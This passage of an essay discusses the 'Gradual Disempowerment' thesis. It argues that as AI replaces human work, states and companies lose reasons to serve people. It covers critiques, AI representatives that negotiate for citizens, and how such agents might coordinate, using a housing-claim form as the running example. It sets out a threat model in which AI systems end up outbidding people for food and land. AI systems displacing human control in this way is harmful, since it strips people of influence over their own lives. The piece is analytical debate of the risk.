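An office that monitors its website directly has little need for complaints to detect a rising failure rate, since a test program would detect it sooner. But somebody has to choose what to monitor, and an office that tests whether applications go through won't discover that a letter frightens the people who receive it. Bainbridge and Norman both warn that too many alarms confuse people. Bainbridge also asks who will notice if the alarm system itself stops working, a problem that complaints avoid because they don't depend on the office's equipment.

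Monitoring also puts little pressure on a manager to act, especially if every application still arrives.

### Why institutions need people

An institution has more reason to act on a fault if it needs something from the people affected. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the future of whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures mostly serve people's interests for two reasons. The explicit reason is that people steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The implicit reason is that the systems can't work without people. States have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, so rulers had a reason to educate them and extend their political rights. Companies need workers, whose wages let them buy what companies sell. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone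 to labour for over a century.

Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit reason may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. They expect AI to weaken it in stages:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most work, including making decisions. Organisations that insist on human involvement lose out to those that don't.
2. Companies and states then depend less on people, so they have less reason to give them what they want.
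3. People's deliberate influence weakens as well. A strike achieves little if AI can do the work, and a boycott achieves little if the boycotters have hardly any money to spend.
4. The changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more.
5. In the end, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens to them.

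This outcome doesn't require an AI system to seize power. In a milder version, people are richer than before but have little say in how society develops. In the worst version, they can't afford food or land because AI systems outbid them.

Tax forms are an example of how hidden faults fit into this theory. If a form is so confusing that many people fill it in wrongly or give up, the government loses revenue, which gives it a selfish reason to improve the form. If AI agents fill in the form correctly, the government still gets the money it needs from people, however bad the form is. It therefore no longer has that reason to make sure people understand what it is asking for.

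Kulveit and colleagues go further than the argument about silent workarounds, which assumes that an institution would repair its faults if it knew about them. They describe institutions that may know what people want but have little to lose by ignoring it. Better monitoring would help an institution that is unaware of its faults, but not one that has little reason to fix them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that delegation may reduce people's influence if they grow dependent on AI systems and lose practical ways to contest or replace them. A charity keeps one of those ways if its advisers can still file claims by hand.

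The theory draws on history, but the outcome it predicts has never happened, so nobody can test it directly. Retired people are one reason to doubt it. Most of them neither work nor serve in the army, yet democratic governments take great care not to upset them, because they vote. Explicit influence may therefore survive without the implicit kind. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that retired people have allies among workers who expect to retire one day, and that a population in which nobody's work was needed would have no such allies.

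Critics have also questioned the idea of a slow, steady decline. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment share an assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption could be wrong if, for instance, badly run institutions could no longer supply the electricity and chips AI needs.

Smaller losses of influence don't depend on AI replacing most human work. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes government as a loop in which citizens send demands, institutions turn them into decisions, and citizens respond to the results. It argues that AI is already beginning to weaken the connections between these stages. In a public consultation, for example, AI-written submissions can mislead officials about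 how much people care, even if each one comes from a real person.

### An AI representative for everyone

If institutions and companies use AI, people could have their own AI representatives to negotiate, complain and argue for them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such representatives. But *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, by one of the same researchers, argues that these would help only a little, because companies and states would have them too.

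A person who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but a clever opponent can sometimes outthink them because they are human. With AI on both sides, the company could pay for a much stronger model and let it work on the case for much longer. Even if every AI representative were equally capable, the company's could share information and follow a single plan, while those of a million individuals would each pursue a different aim. The co-author therefore thinks people also need something like a state that is committed to giving its citizens power.

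Some readers were more hopeful. One had already proposed that the government give every citizen an equally capable AI representative and have the representatives debate under fixed rules, like a parliament as large as the population. This would address the unequal strength of the models, at least among citizens. Another replied that AI representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators. This reader also suggested that future technology might let people leave a society that had stopped serving them and live independently in space, an extreme form of Hirschman's exit.

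None of them could cite much evidence. The co-author's research group had begun experiments in which AI systems bargained with one another, but cut the experiments back almost to nothing for lack of money.

The disagreement about coordination matters even for something as small as the housing form. Suppose 5,000 claimants each have a loyal representative. If each representative re-enters its own client's lost answers, the office never hears about the fault. If the representatives pool their records, they can show the office that its form lost answers 5,000 times last year, which would be better evidence than any one claimant could collect. But representatives that serve only their own clients would have an incentive to free ride, as people do, so someone would have to design them to cooperate.

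Even a well-documented joint complaint may achieve little if the office has nothing to lose by ignoring it. Votes would then be the claimants' strongest remaining source of pressure. A parliament of representatives could add to that pressure only if the government agreed to be bound by its decisions. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a government has less reason to agree when it needs its citizens less.
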